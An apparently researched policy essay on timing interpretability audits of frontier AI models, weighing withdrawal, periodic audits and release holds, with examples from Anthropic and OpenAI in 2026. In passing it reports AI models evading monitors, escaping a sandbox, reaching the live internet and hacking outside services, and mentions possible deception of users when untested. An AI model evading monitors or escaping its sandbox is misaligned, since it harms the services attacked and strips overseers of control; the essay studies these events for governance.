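Developers can act quickly when they have to. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its most capable public model, less than five hours after receiving the order on it. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Willison's script, which sent the model a greeting about once a minute, got its last reply just before 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm.

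A developer can also restrict only some uses of a model. Fable 5's classifiers send most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Restricting topics would do little about the problems that interpretability audits usually look for. If auditors found that a model deceives users when it believes nobody is testing it, the deception could occur on any topic. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra comes closer to what is needed, because it checks for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. But it is expensive, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to. If an audit finds a serious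 problem with a model's goals, the developer may have to withdraw the model and move users to an older one.

A long audit of real use also has to sample transcripts from the start, before they are deleted. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to help it detect attacks, then deletes it in almost all cases. An auditor who first looked at the transcripts in the eighth week would find the first month's gone. Sampling is possible only if Anthropic's privacy rules allow auditors to read the transcripts.

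The plan should also settle who will act on a finding, and how soon. OpenAI's rule for its research systems is a good example. When its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An interpretability finding would need days of checking, but the plan could likewise restrict the model by default unless someone shows by a set date that the finding is wrong.

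Limited internal use can serve as a stage between testing and release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that a small group of staff had been using. It failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Internal use exposed far fewer people than a public release would have, but it was not harmless, since in one failure the model got around its sandbox.

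When an audit runs after release, the model may harm people before the auditors report a problem. This approach offers little protection with an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw it. For models on the developer's own servers, a growing delay between findings and restrictions is the sign that the approach is failing. An audit log that records both dates would show the delay. If the auditors report a problem in week three and the model is unchanged in week eight, the power to restrict it has had no practical effect.

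### Auditing at fixed intervals

A developer can also schedule an audit every few months that covers everything it is using, instead of tying audits to individual models. The auditors then know their deadlines a year ahead, and a rushed release can't shorten their work. They can also cover risks that involve several models or the company's systems as a whole.

Anthropic already reports on risk in this way. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version adopted in February 2026, calls for a risk report every three to six months. The difficulty is that a frontier model may not stay current for that long. If a developer audits every $P$ days and a model is its newest for $g$ days, the chance that an audit date falls within that time is

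$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{g}{P}\right)$$

assuming that release dates are unrelated to audit dates. The median gap between Opus models was 70 days. An audit every three months would therefore catch such a model while it was the newest about 77% of the time, and an audit every six months only 38% of the time. For Opus 4.7, which lasted 42 days, the chances would have been 46% and 23%.

METR's Frontier Risk Report has the same limitation. It came out in May 2026. By the end of July, according to Epoch AI's table, Anthropic had released Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6. Anyone relying on the report in August would have had to check whether its conclusions still held for these four newer models.

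Anthropic partly makes up for this with updates. It published a risk report in August 2026, and when Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, the system card described only what had changed since the report. According to the card, there was less evidence for two of the report's claims because staff had used the new model for less time. A full review every few months with a short update for each release seems the most practical form of periodic audit. But each update needs its own interpretability check, because an old report can't show what has since changed inside the model.

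In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare several schedules for a developer's internal auditors, who would report to its board. They find that conclusions about a model go out of date faster than conclusions about security systems or management. Annual audits suit decision-making structures, which change slowly. For models, they favour audits every three to six months, but only for the riskiest areas or after a serious incident, because each audit takes staff away from other safety work.

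They also describe rapid reviews, which are quick by the standards of corporate auditing and give limited assurance within six to eight weeks of an unexpected event. Opus 4.7 was the newest Opus for exactly six weeks, so even a six-week review that started on its release day would have ended on the day its successor came out.

A periodic audit report can appear on schedule and still leave out the models that matter. The simplest check is to compare the newest snapshot in the report with the models the company is using on the day of publication. A developer on a six-month schedule also should not wait for the next report after a serious incident. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Gomez and colleagues suggest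 agreeing in advance on the events that trigger an extra audit, including safety incidents and unexpected jumps in capability.

### Holding the release

A hold lets the auditors finish their planned audit on the intended model. Anthropic would have had to wait 54 days for the 12-week audit of Opus 4.7 to finish, even with the 30-day head start.

Anthropic has waited longer than that before a general release. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners on 7 April 2026 and said that wider release of models with such abilities would have to wait for stronger safeguards. General release came 63 days later, with a different model, Fable 5. One person could have traced 50 prompts in that time, with nearly two weeks to spare. However, Anthropic waited because of the risk of misuse, not because an interpretability audit was unfinished.

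Anthropic also shortened that wait by accepting cruder safeguards. It said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Those safeguards sent most biology requests to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones. A developer with an unresolved audit finding could similarly release the model only for uses where the finding doesn't matter, for example by offering it as a chat assistant before letting it act on its own for hours.

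The suspension of Fable 5 in June is a precedent for withdrawing a model, but a poor example of how to conduct an audit. The government ordered the suspension without warning, and Anthropic and its partners spent the 19 days on a single technique for getting past the safeguards. Nobody appears to have used the time to learn more about the model's internals.

OpenAI's pauses were closer to the developer choosing to put safety first. In August the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Afterward, its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued. Meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

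The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run found a gap in the network filters and reached the live internet. It was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, and then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

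Eleven days is long enough for a targeted check but much too short for a four-week audit. This pause also covered evaluation, so auditors who needed to run the model would probably have had to stop too. A developer that pauses work for safety reasons should exempt the audit where it can, or at least restart it first. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure systems ahead of other research.

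A hold also needs a condition for ending it. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a search of the literature for rules on when a developer may resume after a pause. The search found no numbers and no solid framework, apart from one for protecting a model's weights. The usual wording, that risk should fall to "an acceptable level", doesn't define what is acceptable. OpenAI set a more definite condition in September, saying it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more adversarial testing.

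For an interpretability audit, the condition could be a result on the final snapshot. A developer might hold a model because inhibiting its awareness of being tested makes it deceive users, and release it once the same test shows no more deception than in the previous model. The post also mentions a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to make the standard for resuming stricter than the one for stopping. This would help when measurements are noisy and a model could otherwise be held one week and cleared the next by chance.

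When a hold doesn't work, the same kind of problem comes back. The September escape came 33 days after OpenAI announced its August pause and new security measures. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack "proved insufficient". A hold that ends on a fixed date, whatever the auditors have found, is likely to fail too.

### The cost of waiting alone

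The main argument against holding a release for an audit is that the developer gives its rivals time to catch up and may lose customers for good. A four-week hold would last about half the median time between capability records. If only careful developers wait, the least careful one may end up with the leading model, and the public would be no safer.

OpenAI has made this argument about itself. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, write that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. They also describe the pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. They propose shared rules that would require every developer to show that its safeguards work before it passes an agreed level of capability. Each company could then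 wait without wondering what the others were doing.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds a role for governments, which would change the incentives and help to monitor compliance. That matters because a voluntary agreement puts the most pressure on whichever company is behind. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it, so an auditor can't yet use it to determine how long a model should wait.

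Short delays may do less harm than the argument implies, though the evidence is thin. Fable 5 lost 19 days to its suspension and still led Epoch AI's index throughout July. OpenAI released Astra 16 days after announcing its August pause and 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol, exactly the company's median gap between releases. Astra might have come out sooner without the pause, and neither company has published what it lost in sales. Still, neither company visibly lost its place at the frontier after a delay of two or three weeks.

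A rival would probably set a new record during a 54-day delay, so a developer is much more likely to accept a short hold for a specific finding than a long one for a complete audit.

The finding also has to be serious enough to justify delaying a release. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reports the company's warning that a standard of withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases if applied across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the point carries over to interpretability. Auditors can find something odd inside almost any frontier model if they look for long enough, and a rule that stopped a release for every odd feature would not last. A better trigger would be a finding that has survived a steering test with controls and bears on how the model will behave in use. The result for Opus 4.7 might have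 met that standard, and a two-week hold would have given Anthropic a chance to check.
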